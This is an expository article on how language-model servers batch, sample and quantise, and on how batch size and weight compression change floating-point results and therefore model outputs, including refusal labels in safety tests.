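# Batch size and sampling temperature in the serving of quantised language models

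## What a language-model server does with a request

Serving a language model means running the trained model to answer requests from people or other programs. The model consists of a large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed sequence of calculations that turns text into a score for every possible next piece of text. A server is a program that holds the weights on an accelerator, usually a graphics processor (GPU), receives requests and returns answers. Researchers often use vLLM, an open-source server.

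A language model's answer depends on how the server computes the request, as well as on the prompt and the weights. A server computes many requests together, and the number it computes in one pass is the batch size. It often stores the weights in fewer bits than the developer used in training, which is one form of quantisation. It also chooses each piece of text partly at random, and the sampling temperature controls how random the choice is. The serving state is everything that affects how the server computes a request, other than the prompt and the weights the developer released. It therefore includes any decision to compress those weights. Developers test in one serving state whether a model refuses harmful requests, and people then use the model in many others.

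### One request, token by token

Gordic's *Inside vLLM* traces a request with the prompt "The capital of France is", a limit of 50 output tokens and a temperature of 0.7. The server first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. It attaches an ID, an arrival time and the sampling settings, and puts the request in a waiting queue. The engine then repeats a loop in which a scheduler selects requests for the next step, the model runs once over all of them (a forward pass), and the engine adds the new tokens to their requests and checks whether any have finished.

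In the prefill stage, the model processes all the prompt tokens in parallel. Each layer computes two vectors for each token, a key and a value, which the model uses when it processes later tokens. At the last position of the prompt, the model produces a score called a logit for each token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more likely that token is to come next.

The server then chooses one token. It divides the logits by the temperature, converts the results into probabilities and samples from them. A lower temperature shifts probability towards the highest-scoring tokens. In practice, temperature 0 means greedy decoding, in which the server always takes the token with the highest logit. Operators and users can also restrict sampling to the k highest-scoring tokens (top-k), or to the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p (top-p).

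After the first token, the server starts decoding. In each decode pass, the model runs over only the newest token and produces the logits for the next one. A 50-token answer therefore takes one prefill pass, if the prompt fits into one, and 49 decode passes. Each pass depends on all the tokens chosen so far, so a different choice early in the answer can change what follows. Decoding ends for a request when the model produces a special end token, when the answer reaches its length limit, or when it contains a stop string set by the client.

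### The KV cache and prefix reuse

Decoding can work on one token at a time because the server keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory, in the KV cache. vLLM divides this cache into blocks of 16 tokens by default, and Gordic gives the size of a block in one layer as 2 × 16 × the number of key/value heads × the size of a head × the bytes per number. With 8 key/value heads of size 128 and 2 bytes per number, a block takes 65,536 bytes per layer. A model with 28 such layers needs about 1.8 megabytes for every 16 tokens, or roughly 230 megabytes for a 2,000-token conversation. According to *GAUSS* (Bharadwaj, Mallick and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft report on a simulator of serving systems, memory for these blocks limits how many requests can share an accelerator more than computing power does.

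Many requests begin with the same text, such as a long set of instructions that an operator puts before every user's message. In prefix reuse, a server uses the keys and values from an earlier request to skip that part of prefill. vLLM computes a hash, a short fingerprint, for every full block of the prompt. Each hash also depends on the block before it, so a match must begin at the first token and continue without a gap. Because only full blocks can match, if two prompts share exactly their first 100 tokens, vLLM reuses 96 and recomputes 4. The batching system in Hugging Face's Transformers library has a default block of 256 tokens and would reuse none of them.

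Reusing a stored prefix also helps in conversations, since each new turn repeats the whole history. *Efficient Agentic LLM Serving over SSD-based Sparse KV Storage* (2026) uses the term *append prefill* for processing only the tokens that the latest turn has added. But a prefix stays available only while there is memory to hold it. vLLM discards the least recently used blocks first (*PrefixBench-H100*, 2026), so the chance of a match depends on what else the server has handled since.

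### Why servers batch, and who sets the batch size

A decode step has to read all the model's weights from memory to produce one token. For a model of 3 billion parameters at 2 bytes each, a common size in safety tests of open models, that means moving 6 gigabytes for a fragment of a word. If 16 requests share the step, the same 6 gigabytes yield 16 tokens. Bharadwaj and colleagues approximate the time for one decode step as

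p + q(C/B) + rB

where B is the batch size, C is the total number of context tokens that the batch holds, and p, q and r are constants fitted to the engine and the accelerator. Each step costs p once, however many requests share it, so the cost per token falls as the batch grows. Beyond some size the arithmetic itself becomes the bottleneck. Throughput then stops improving, while every user waits longer between tokens. Money explains why operators push towards that point: Hugging Face's *Unlocking asynchronicity in continuous batching* (2026) puts the rent of one H200, an Nvidia data-centre GPU, at around $5 an hour, and the bill is the same whether the chip serves one user or fifty.

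Static batching is the oldest way to form a batch. The server takes a fixed group of requests and starts no new ones until the slowest has finished. Suppose three requests need 4, 2 and 1 output tokens. The group runs for 4 steps with 3 places in each, and only 7 of the 12 places produce a needed token. Modular, an AI infrastructure company, describes a variant called dynamic batching, in which the server collects requests that arrive within a time window and starts early if the group fills up. Short requests still wait for the longest one in their group to finish.

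Synchronised batching is used mostly in experiments. A tester sends several requests at once so that the server can compute them together, though this is not guaranteed. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) distinguishes this "synchronized dispatch" from "true batching", in which the tester explicitly submits the prompts as one batch.

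Modern servers use continuous batching, which the research system Orca introduced. Requests join and leave the running batch at every token step. In the example above, the place of the one-token request goes to a waiting request at the very next step. (Batch prompting, the subject of Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Batches?*, is a different thing: it packs several questions into one prompt and so changes the text that the model reads.)

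Under continuous batching, the operator sets a maximum batch size, and traffic determines the actual size up to that limit. If five requests arrive each second and each takes four seconds to answer, about twenty are in progress at any time. If traffic doubles, the number rises to at least forty, unless the limit is lower, in which case the excess requests wait in the queue. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore treat batch size as a result of the load and calculate it from the rate of requests and the work each one requires. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that the server's load varies unpredictably from the user's point of view, and the batch size varies with it.

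The batch size can also change while the server is generating an answer. A 300-token answer takes about 300 forward passes, and other requests may arrive or finish between any two of them. An answer therefore has a single batch size only if someone has controlled the traffic.

Other users' requests can affect how the server processes a prompt, as well as the batch size. The scheduler described in Hugging Face's *Continuous batching architecture* limits the tokens processed in each pass and the cache memory in use. By default, it serves requests that are already decoding first, then unfinished prefills, then new arrivals. When a long prompt exceeds the number of tokens left in a pass, the scheduler splits it over several passes, so how a prompt is divided can depend on the other requests being served. If the cache fills up, the server may evict a request that is partway through its answer.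 Unless it has saved a copy of that request's cache elsewhere, it later processes the prompt and partial answer again as one new prompt.

### Number formats and what they apply to

Each number in these calculations has a limited number of bits. Floating-point formats (FP) work like scientific notation. Some bits hold an exponent, which sets the range of sizes, and others hold a fraction, which sets the precision. Integer formats (INT) hold only whole numbers.

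| Format | Bits | What the bits hold | Weights of a 3-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 32 | 1 sign, 8 exponent, 23 fraction | 12 GB |
| FP16 | 16 | 1 sign, 5 exponent, 10 fraction | 6 GB |
| BF16 | 16 | 1 sign, 8 exponent, 7 fraction | 6 GB |
| FP8 | 8 | 1 sign, then 4 exponent and 3 fraction, or 5 and 2 | 3 GB |
| INT8 | 8 | one of 256 whole numbers | 3 GB |
| INT4 | 4 | one of 16 whole numbers | 1.5 GB |

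FP16 and BF16 take the same space, but FP16 is more precise and BF16 has a wider range. Just above 1, neighbouring values are 1/1024 apart in FP16 and 1/128 apart in BF16. The largest finite FP16 value is 65,504, while BF16 covers about the same range as FP32. Arithmetic in every format rounds after each operation, so the order of additions can change the last digits of a sum.

The quantiser needs a scale to store weights as integers. If the largest absolute value in a group of weights is 0.70 and INT4 uses whole numbers from −7 to 7, the scale is 0.70 / 7 = 0.10. A weight of 0.23 is stored as the integer 2, which the server later reads back as 0.20. Storing the weight in fewer bits introduces an error of 0.03. The sizes in the table leave out the small amount of extra space that the integer formats need for the scales.

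A server can quantise three sets of numbers: weights, activations and the KV cache. Weights are fixed, so an operator can compress them once, before deployment. Activations are the intermediate results that the model computes from a particular request, so the server has to quantise them while it processes that request. The KV cache holds keys and values, which the server may compress when it stores them. In the shorthand for weights and activations, W4A16 means 4-bit weights with 16-bit activations, and W8A8 means 8 bits for both. In the W8A8 scheme in vLLM's *Compression Schemes*, each channel of a weight matrix has a scale set in advance, while the server computes a new scale for each token's activations. The shorthand doesn't cover KV-cache quantisation, which is a separate choice, as *Open Source Model Quantization Strategies* (2026) makes clear. Two servers with the same W4A16 weights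 can therefore still store keys and values at different precisions.

Some common quantisation names refer to a method and others to a file format. GPTQ and AWQ are methods for choosing low-bit weights, usually 4-bit, using sample text. GPTQ rounds a layer's weights step by step and adjusts those not yet rounded to offset the error. AWQ rescales the weights that are multiplied by the largest activations, so that rounding damages them less. GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on personal computers, and it supports many levels of quantisation. Q8_0 stores 8-bit integers in blocks of 32 weights with one scale per block. Q4_K_M stores most weights in 4 bits and some of the more sensitive matrices in more, so it averages somewhat more than 4 bits per weight.

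### Chosen settings and momentary conditions

People choose part of the serving state, and the rest depends on conditions at the time of the request. The vLLM documentation shows that, at start-up, an operator can set the data type of weights and activations, the weight quantisation method, the data type of the KV cache, whether prefixes are reused, the maximum number of requests in one pass, and the default temperature. If the operator sets no temperature, vLLM takes the default from a configuration file that comes with the model. A client can override the default in the request, as in Gordic's example, which uses 0.7, so on many servers both the operator and the user influence the temperature.

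A server processes each request under conditions that depend partly on the operator's settings and partly on load and timing. The operator sets the maximum batch size, but the actual size depends on traffic. The operator can also turn on prefix reuse, but the cache may no longer hold a given prefix when a request arrives. The operator can record every setting before the server starts, but can at best log the momentary conditions afterwards. This difference matters for any safety certificate, meaning a documented claim that the rate of harmful output stays below a bound under stated conditions. Setting the maximum batch size to 1 would remove the uncertainty about batch size, but would lose nearly all the throughput gained from batching.

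### Counting changes in refusal

An answer is labelled a refusal if the model declines to do what the prompt asks, and compliance if the model does it. In different parts of the work, Kadadekar assigns these labels by automatic pattern matching, with a second language model as judge, and by hand. The choice of method can change the label even when the model's behaviour is the same, because a pattern matcher can miss a refusal phrased in unfamiliar words.

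A label flip occurs when the answer to a prompt is judged to have a different label under two conditions. Churn is the share of prompts whose label flips in either direction. Net shift is the change in the rate of a label after opposite flips cancel. The table shows the labels for ten invented prompts, each run once alone and once in a batch of 8. R means refusal and C means compliance.

| Prompt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
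|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | R | R | R | R | R | R | R | C | C | C |
| Batch of 8 | R | R | C | R | R | C | R | C | R | C |
| Flip | | | R→C | | | R→C | | | C→R | |

Three labels in ten flip, so churn is 30%. The refusal rate falls from 70% to 60%, a net shift of −10 percentage points. In general, if a of n prompts flip from refusal to compliance and b flip the other way, churn is (a + b)/n and the net shift in the refusal rate is (b − a)/n. If prompt 6 had stayed a refusal, churn would be 20% and the net shift zero. Someone who compared only the two refusal rates would then see no difference, even though prompt 3 went from refusal to compliance.

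## How batch size changes the arithmetic

The same prompt can get one answer when it runs alone and another in a batch of 8, even at temperature 0, where the server does no random sampling. The batch size affects the order in which the GPU adds numbers, which changes how the results are rounded. In exact arithmetic, the other requests in the batch would not affect the answer.

### Why the order of additions matters

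FP16 has 10 fraction bits, so its values between 2048 and 4096 are 2 apart. It cannot represent 2049, so the standard rule for ties rounds 2048 + 1 back to 2048. Adding another 1 gives 2048 again. Adding the two 1s first gives 2, and 2048 + 2 is 2050, the correct total. Floating-point addition is therefore non-associative, meaning that how the terms are grouped can change the result.

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the order of addition changes the result. In BF16, adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in that order gives about 1.0078, but adding the 1 before the 0.0027 gives exactly 1. In FP32, both orders give the same result. Longer sums have more possible totals. Thinking Machines Lab added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different results.

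GPU programs reduce the problem by keeping the running total in a wider format than the inputs. Matrix multiplication on 16-bit numbers mostly accumulates in FP32, where 2048 + 1 + 1 is 2050 in either order. Much smaller differences remain. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compares the results of the same FP32 multiplications on three types of GPU, which add in different orders. Where the results differed, the largest gaps were between 0.3 and 5 millionths of the output's scale, about four orders of magnitude below BF16 rounding.

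However, the server usually rounds the total back to 16 bits before the next operation uses it, which removes most of the tiny differences. But two FP32 totals on opposite sides of a rounding boundary become neighbouring 16-bit values. Just above 1 in BF16, this turns a difference of a millionth into a difference of 1/128. The next layer starts from these slightly different inputs, and a model has dozens of layers.

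### Same batch, same bits

A kernel is a program that carries out one operation on a GPU. It is run-to-run deterministic if it produces the same bits every time it runs on the same inputs. It is batch-invariant if a request's results stay the same, bit for bit, whatever else is in the batch. Most kernels in a language-model server are run-to-run deterministic but not batch-invariant.

Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two BF16 matrices 1,000 times and got identical bits every time. In another test, the lab multiplied a single row by a matrix, first alone and then as the first of 2,048 rows. The other rows should not affect the first row's result, but the largest discrepancy was 1,669.25. It was this large because the inputs went up to 1,000, so their products reached a million and mostly cancelled. Running the script again on the same GPU and software gives the same discrepancy.

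In this test, the number of rows in a batch affects a request's result, but the contents of the other rows do not. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) explains that each token's calculation uses only its own inputs, so the rest of the batch affects only how the kernel arranges the additions. Most standard kernels are also position-invariant, which *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines as giving a request the same result anywhere in a batch of fixed shape. Whether the other seven requests in a batch of 8 are harmless or harmful should therefore make little difference to a safety test, provided that they have the same lengths. Mixture-of-experts models can be an exception.

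### Three operations that sum over many numbers

A GPU has many cores that work in parallel, and kernels divide the work according to the shape of the input to keep the cores busy. Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with two cores and rows of four numbers. If there are four rows, each core takes whole rows and adds them from left to right. If there is only one row, the kernel keeps both cores busy by giving each one a pair of numbers, then adds the two partial sums. In FP16, the row 2047, 1, 1, 1 adds up to 2048 when one core takes the whole row and 2050 when two cores share it.

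Operations that treat each number separately, such as doubling every entry, do not have this problem because they involve no sum. According to Thinking Machines Lab, RMSNorm, matrix multiplication and attention are the three operations in a language model that do have it.

RMSNorm rescales the vector that represents a token so that its entries stay in a steady range. For a vector of n entries, it computes

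xᵢ · wᵢ / √((x₁² + … + xₙ²)/n)

where wᵢ is a weight from training. The sum under the root often has thousands of terms. When a pass contains many tokens, each core can handle whole vectors. When it contains few, the kernel may split the sum for one vector across several cores, which changes the order of the additions.

Matrix multiplication takes most of the computing time. Every output is a sum of K products, where K is the length of the input vector. The kernel divides the grid of outputs into tiles and assigns each tile to a core. In Thinking Machines Lab's example, a grid of 1,024 by 1,024 outputs with tiles of 128 by 128 makes 64 tiles, too few to occupy the whole GPU. The kernel can then use split-K, in which several cores each add part of the K products for the same tile and the kernel combines their partial sums. One side of the grid is the number of tokens in the pass, so a larger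 batch makes more tiles and reduces the need for split-K.

Tile size can also change the order of addition. GPUs have units called tensor cores that multiply whole blocks of numbers and add the products in an internal order. A small batch would leave most of a large block empty, so the software switches to a smaller block, and the tensor cores may then add the products in a different order. At a batch size of 1, the fastest kernels usually avoid tensor cores. Libraries such as Nvidia's cuBLAS make these choices automatically from the shape of the matrices, as Cooper and colleagues describe. Quantised weights need separate kernels, with their own set of choices.

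To process a new token, attention also sums the stored values of every earlier token, weighted by how well each token's stored key matches the new token. During decoding, each request contributes only one new token, so a small batch leaves many cores idle. The kernel may therefore split each request's KV cache across cores. With 1,000 tokens in the cache and four splits, each core handles 250 tokens, and the kernel then combines the four results. A larger batch needs fewer splits per request, so the kernel adds the same values in a different order.

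The sums in attention can also depend on how the server has divided the prompt. Suppose a kernel works in blocks of 32 tokens, and a prompt has 80 tokens in the cache and 48 new ones. If the kernel handles cached and new tokens separately, it needs three blocks for the cached tokens and two for the new ones. If all 128 tokens were new, they would fill exactly four blocks. Reusing a cached prefix can therefore change the arithmetic even when the batch size is fixed.

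The same can happen when the scheduler splits a long prompt over several passes. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* describes two 6,000-token prompts arriving at SGLang, another open-source server, with a limit of 8,192 tokens per pass. The first pass takes all of one prompt and 2,192 tokens of the other. If the first prompt were shorter, the second would be split at a later token.

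### A larger batch need not mean a larger difference

Because a library picks from a limited set of kernels, the results change in jumps as the batch grows. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, compared lone and batched runs of Qwen2.5-0.5B, Alibaba's half-billion-parameter model. Batches of 16, 32 and 64 produced identical statistics, which suggests that the GPU added numbers in the same order in all three. The table shows how often the logit margin changed at all in the instruction-tuned version, in BF16.

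| Tokens in the sequence | Batch of 8 | Batch of 16 | Batch of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 53.8% | 54.8% | 54.8% |
| 384 | 53.5% | 54.3% | 0% |
| 512 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Testing only sequences of 512 tokens would suggest that batch size had no effect on this model. These gaps depend on the model, the GPU and the software library, so a setting that shows no gap here may show one elsewhere. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found a similar pattern with one prompt on Qwen3-8B. In a batch of 8 copies, the answer first differed from the single-copy run at token 58, while batches of 32 and 128 matched that run. One prompt cannot show how often this happens, but it shows that a match at a large batch size does not guarantee a match at a smaller one.

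### From the last bit to a different answer

Under greedy decoding, a small change in the logits affects the chosen token only if it changes which logit is highest. Suppose a new order of additions moves each logit by at most ε. In the worst case, the highest logit falls by ε and the runner-up rises by ε, so the token stays the same whenever the original margin between them is greater than 2ε.

Yuan and colleagues show the next-word probabilities at a point where two runs of the same prompt diverged. In the first run, "know" had 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the second, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The difference between two words' logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so the logits differed by about 0.125 in the first run and almost zero in the second. BF16 values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so a shift of one rounding step in one logit would account for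 the change of word.

Such near ties are uncommon. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty ran the half-billion-parameter model over 32,640 positions in FP16, first alone and then in a batch of 32. The top token changed at 62 positions (0.19%). The margin was below 0.05 at all 62, although only 4.3% of all positions had a margin that small. Repeating the run alone changed no tokens, which rules out random variation between runs as the cause.

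The number format strongly affected how many tokens changed. On an Nvidia L4 GPU, the same comparison produced none in FP32, 45 in FP16 and 320 in BF16. The typical change in the margin was about eight times as large in BF16 as in FP16, which matches the ratio of their rounding steps.

Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *MarginGate*, measured five models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on maths and coding problems. They found that batching changed the token at 0.3% to 1.3% of positions, counting only up to the first difference in each answer. In four of the models, the token from the comparison run was always among the three highest-scoring candidates. In the fifth, a reasoning model, about a tenth of the changes involved a token outside the top 50.

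These rates are high enough to affect most long answers. If every token has the same independent 0.5% chance of changing, the chance that 300 tokens in a row stay the same is 0.995³⁰⁰, or about 22%. That assumption is crude, because some answers contain many more near ties than others, but Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty got a comparable result from a fine-tuned version of their small model. Its answers to school maths problems averaged 119 tokens, and 53.8% of them differed between a run alone and a run in a batch of 32.

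Once two runs of the same request differ by a token, the model is continuing a different text in each. Gond and colleagues ran 350 requests through Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, first one at a time and then at six requests per second. The two answers to a request commonly matched for hundreds of tokens. After the first difference, most pairs matched for almost no tokens before differing again.

Researchers disagree about whether the errors build up before the first different token. Yuan and colleagues write that small errors accumulate as the model generates text. Chu and colleagues tested this by comparing the KV cache of a batched run with that of a reference run. The deviation stayed flat until the first different token, when the error in Llama-3.1-8B's last-layer keys jumped 41-fold. On this evidence, long answers diverge more often because they contain more near ties, and the arithmetic is no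 less reliable at token 500 than at token 5.

Batch size also matters at temperatures above 0. If only two tokens are plausible, with probabilities p and 1 − p, a small change d in the margin changes p by about p(1 − p)d at temperature 1. With d = 0.125, a probability of 50% moves by about 3 percentage points and a probability of 99% by about 0.1 points. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in four models of 8 to 12 billion parameters at batch sizes from 2 to 16. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 hardly moved.

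### One thousand identical requests

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature 0, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The lab received 80 distinct answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times.

All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth, May 11, 1918. At token 103, where the answers gave his birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". The 992 must then have split many more times, since no single answer appeared more than 78 times. When the lab repeated the experiment with batch-invariant kernels, which fix the order of additions, all 1,000 answers were the same.

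LMSYS ran a smaller test on Qwen3-8B. It sent one prompt in batches of varying size and got three or four distinct answers in 50 trials, depending on the attention kernel. With the server's deterministic mode on, every trial gave the same answer.

Thinking Machines Lab rejects an older explanation based on concurrency, in which a GPU's cores work at the same time and finish in an unpredictable order. If each core added its result to a shared total as soon as it finished (an atomic add), the order of additions would differ from run to run. Thinking Machines Lab quotes Yuan and colleagues as an example of this explanation.

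The lab objects that a language model's forward pass normally contains no atomic adds. Its kernels combine partial sums in a fixed order, so the same batch gives the same bits regardless of the order in which the cores finish. The load on the server does vary from one request to the next, and the batch size varies with it. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found no changes when they reran prompts alone, which supports the lab's argument, because a random finishing order should sometimes have changed the output. Cooper and colleagues note that classic split-K kernels do use atomic adds, so the argument covers the kernels that servers normally use, but an unusual one could still vary between runs.

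Nobody could record or reproduce a random finishing order, but if the shape of the batch is the cause instead, a tester who controls the traffic can in principle reproduce the result on the same hardware and software.

### Batch size, GPU count and GPU type

In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (NeurIPS 2025), Yuan and colleagues measured how much such changes affect test scores. They ran four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on vLLM with greedy decoding. Each model answered the same maths and programming problems in 12 configurations, covering every combination of GPU type (Nvidia A100 or L40S), GPU count (two or four) and batch size (8, 16 or 32). They repeated the tests in BF16, FP16 and FP32.

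The most unstable case was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model that writes out long chains of thought, on the 30 competition problems of AIME'24. Over the 12 configurations, the standard deviation of its accuracy was 9.15 percentage points in BF16, 5.74 in FP16 and zero in FP32. The BF16 result appears in the paper's summary as "up to 9% variation in accuracy", which understates the gap between the best and worst scores. But each problem is worth 3.3 points, so a standard deviation of 9 points is fewer than three problems. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the same model's standard deviation in BF16 was only 1.04 points.

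Answer length varied even more. For each AIME'24 problem, the researchers computed the standard deviation of answer length across the 12 configurations. These standard deviations averaged 9,190 tokens, compared with 211 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which does not write long chains of thought. Part of that gap arises because the test allowed reasoning models up to 32,768 tokens and the others only 2,048.

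The paper also gives separate scores for six of the configurations, all on A100 GPUs. The DeepSeek model's BF16 scores, converted into numbers of correct answers, are as follows.

| Test | GPUs | Batch of 8 | Batch of 16 | Batch of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME'24, 30 problems | 2 | 14 | 14 | 11 |
| AIME'24, 30 problems | 4 | 13 | 16 | 14 |
| MATH500, 500 problems | 2 | 435 | 431 | 429 |
| MATH500, 500 problems | 4 | 427 | 443 | 435 |

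With two GPUs the scores fall as the batch grows, but with four they rise and then fall. No batch size is consistently better. In FP32 the model solved 13 of the AIME'24 problems in all six configurations.

The number of GPUs matters because a server that divides a model over several GPUs has to add up their partial results, which adds another sum with its own order of addition. The type of GPU matters because libraries choose different kernels for different GPUs. To compare these effects with that of batch size, Yuan and colleagues measured the probability of the top token at positions before the answers diverged. For the DeepSeek model on AIME'24 in BF16, changing only the batch size gave this probability a standard deviation of 0.25 to 0.34 percentage points. Varying the type and number of GPUs at a fixed batch size had at least as large an effect, with a standard deviation of 0.38 to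 0.42 points.

Most answers changed in wording but not in correctness. On MATH500 in BF16, between 78% and 100% of problems, depending on the model, received at least two different texts across the 12 configurations, compared with between 2% and 9% in FP32. A token flip may only replace "the" with "that", so comparing texts greatly overstates how often a judged label flips.

Averaging removed most of the variation in scores. When the researchers sampled 64 answers to each AIME'24 problem at temperature 0.7, the DeepSeek model's average accuracy in BF16 had a standard deviation of 0.37 points across the six A100 configurations, compared with 5.44 points under greedy decoding. In these tests, batch size and GPU count mainly added noise to individual answers and had little effect on the model's average ability. However, the tests measured correctness and included no harmful prompts. They also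 didn't include a batch size of 1, so they don't show how running a prompt alone compares with running it in a batch.

### When neighbours compete for the same expert

In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain a set of separate networks, called experts, and a small router that sends each token to only a few of them. If too many tokens go to the same expert, the others wait for it to finish. Some designs therefore limit how many tokens an expert may process in one pass. *Capacity-Aware Inference* (2025) defines the limit as

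C = γN̄

where N̄ is the average number of tokens per expert and γ is a capacity factor that the designer chooses.

Suppose a pass contains 64 tokens and the router sends each token to one of 8 experts. The average is 8 tokens per expert, and a capacity factor of 1.25 gives a limit of 10. If 13 tokens go to the same expert, 3 are over the limit. *OpenMoE* (2024) describes a rule that keeps the earlier tokens and drops the later ones. *From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts* (2023) uses "dropped" for tokens that no expert processes.

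*Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts* (2024) describes a routing scheme in which each expert's token limit applies to the whole batch. Tokens from one user's request can fill an expert and cause the layer to drop a token from another user's request. Ranking tokens by the router's score instead of their position would remove the effect of order, but tokens from different requests would still compete. A token's result therefore depends on the contents of the other requests in the batch as well as their number, and losing an expert's whole contribution can change that result far more than a rounding error would.

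Some evidence suggests that ordinary serving no longer works this way. *Capacity-Aware Inference* presents the expert limit as an addition to what it calls traditional inference. When Thinking Machines Lab changed only the order of additions, all 1,000 of its answers from Qwen3-235B, a mixture-of-experts model, became identical. Zhao and colleagues, who built their system on vLLM, also got identical outputs from Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3, another mixture-of-experts model, while the accompanying requests varied. If an expert limit had been dropping tokens, the outputs would probably have differed in both cases.

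These results cover particular versions and settings of one server, so an operator who uses a different engine still has to check whether it sets a limit. Even without a limit, a last-bit rounding difference can send a token to a different expert when two experts have nearly equal router scores, just as it can change the choice between two nearly tied words.

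## Where quantisation enters the arithmetic of a batch

Quantisation can change how much a batch affects an answer in three ways. Rounding the weights moves the logits and so changes which tokens are nearly tied. An engine may use different kernels for quantised weights depending on how many tokens a pass contains. Finally, a server that quantises activations as it runs needs a scale for them, which requests in the same batch may share. A W4A16 model keeps its activations in 16 bits and needs no such scale, so only W8A8 and similar schemes can have all three effects.

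### Rounding the weights moves the margins

The rounding errors in the weights are the same in every batch. They still matter for batching because they alter the logit margins, which affect how easily a change of batch can produce a different token.

Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, give the exact condition for a change of token. Let z(v) be the logit of token v in one version of the calculation, let a be the token with the highest logit, and let δ(v) be the amount by which a second version changes the logit of v. Leaving exact ties aside, the chosen token changes if and only if some other token v satisfies

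δ(v) − δ(a) > z(a) − z(v)

Suppose the two highest logits are 12.00 and 11.90. If quantisation raises both by 0.30, the choice of token stays the same. If it raises the first by 0.30 and the second by 0.45, the second overtakes the first, because the 0.15 difference between the errors exceeds the original margin of 0.10. A small error that affects the two logits unequally can therefore change the token even when a much larger error that shifts both equally would not.

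The same condition applies when the two versions differ only in their batch. Suppose a change of batch can shift a margin by 0.03. It cannot change a token whose margin is 0.50 in the 16-bit model, but it can change that token if 4-bit weights reduce the margin to 0.02. Rounding can also widen margins, so over a long text it makes the model more sensitive to batching only if it makes near ties more common overall.

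Du and colleagues looked at margins when they compared two 16-bit formats, BF16 and FP16. TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, answered 59 of 100 school maths problems differently in the two formats. Where the answers diverged, the median margin was about 0.00001, and 30 of the 59 positions were exact ties in BF16. At comparable positions in the answers that agreed, the median was 5.9. The error that built up in the model's layers was about the same size in both groups, so it didn't predict which answers would diverge.

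Even this mild change of format can change which problems a model solves. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct solved 27 of 100 maths problems in BF16 and 28 in FP16, a net shift of 1 percentage point, but it solved 9 problems only in BF16 and 10 only in FP16, a churn of 19%. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which solved 66% of the problems when prompted in its own chat format, had churn of only 2%.

### Kernels for few rows and for many

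In each pass, the server stacks the activations into a matrix with one row per token. A request that is decoding adds one row, and a prompt in prefill adds a row for each of its tokens. The server can multiply this matrix by 4-bit weights in two ways. It can use a kernel that unpacks the weights during the multiplication, which reduces memory traffic and suits a small number of rows. Or it can first unpack the whole weight matrix to 16 bits and then use a 16-bit kernel. Unpacking the whole matrix takes the same time for any number of rows, so the time per row falls as rows are added.

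In vLLM's code for AWQ weights, the choice of kernel depends on whether the pass has at least 256 tokens. If a 200-token prompt arrives alone, the server uses the kernel that unpacks the weights as it multiplies. If another user's 100-token prompt joins the same pass, the total is 300 tokens, and the server unpacks the matrix before multiplying for both users. The first user's prompt and the weights haven't changed, but a different kernel now does the additions. Requests that are only decoding would reach this threshold at a batch size of 256.

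Many AWQ models never reach this code, because vLLM automatically converts them to run on a faster kernel called Marlin. YM2132 (2026), a contributor to the project, tested two models in vLLM's optional batch-invariant mode in *Fix AWQ models batch invariance issues*. This mode replaces the ordinary matrix kernels with batch-invariant ones. Qwen3-1.7B in BF16 passed all nine tests of batch invariance, while a 4-bit AWQ version of Qwen3-4B failed seven. Marlin had bypassed the replacement kernels, and when YM2132 made vLLM unpack the AWQ weights first at every batch size, the AWQ model passed all nine.

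The same change repaired three bugs in the mode's FP16 code, so some of the seven failures may have had another cause. The comparison still shows that a guarantee for 16-bit kernels does not necessarily hold for a compressed version of a model. It doesn't show that quantised models depend more on the batch in vLLM's default mode, where 16-bit models depend on it too.

llama.cpp changes kernels at much smaller batch sizes. It shares its GPU code with whisper.cpp, a speech-recognition program. A note on a change to whisper.cpp's CUDA code describes a general threshold of 8 rows, above which the program stops using a kernel built for multiplying single vectors and starts using one built for larger blocks. With that threshold, a ninth decoding request moves the other eight onto a different kernel.

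The developers choose these thresholds for speed. The whisper.cpp change lowers the threshold on some AMD accelerators, which use the block kernel from as few as 4 rows for certain weight formats because those formats take longer to unpack. A later change to llama.cpp's CUDA code sets separate thresholds for each type of hardware and quantisation, after a test on an Nvidia RTX 5090 in which the block kernel was 23% to 41% faster at a batch size of 8. A software update can therefore change which batch sizes share a kernel, even when the model file and GPU stay the same.

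### A scale that depends on the neighbours

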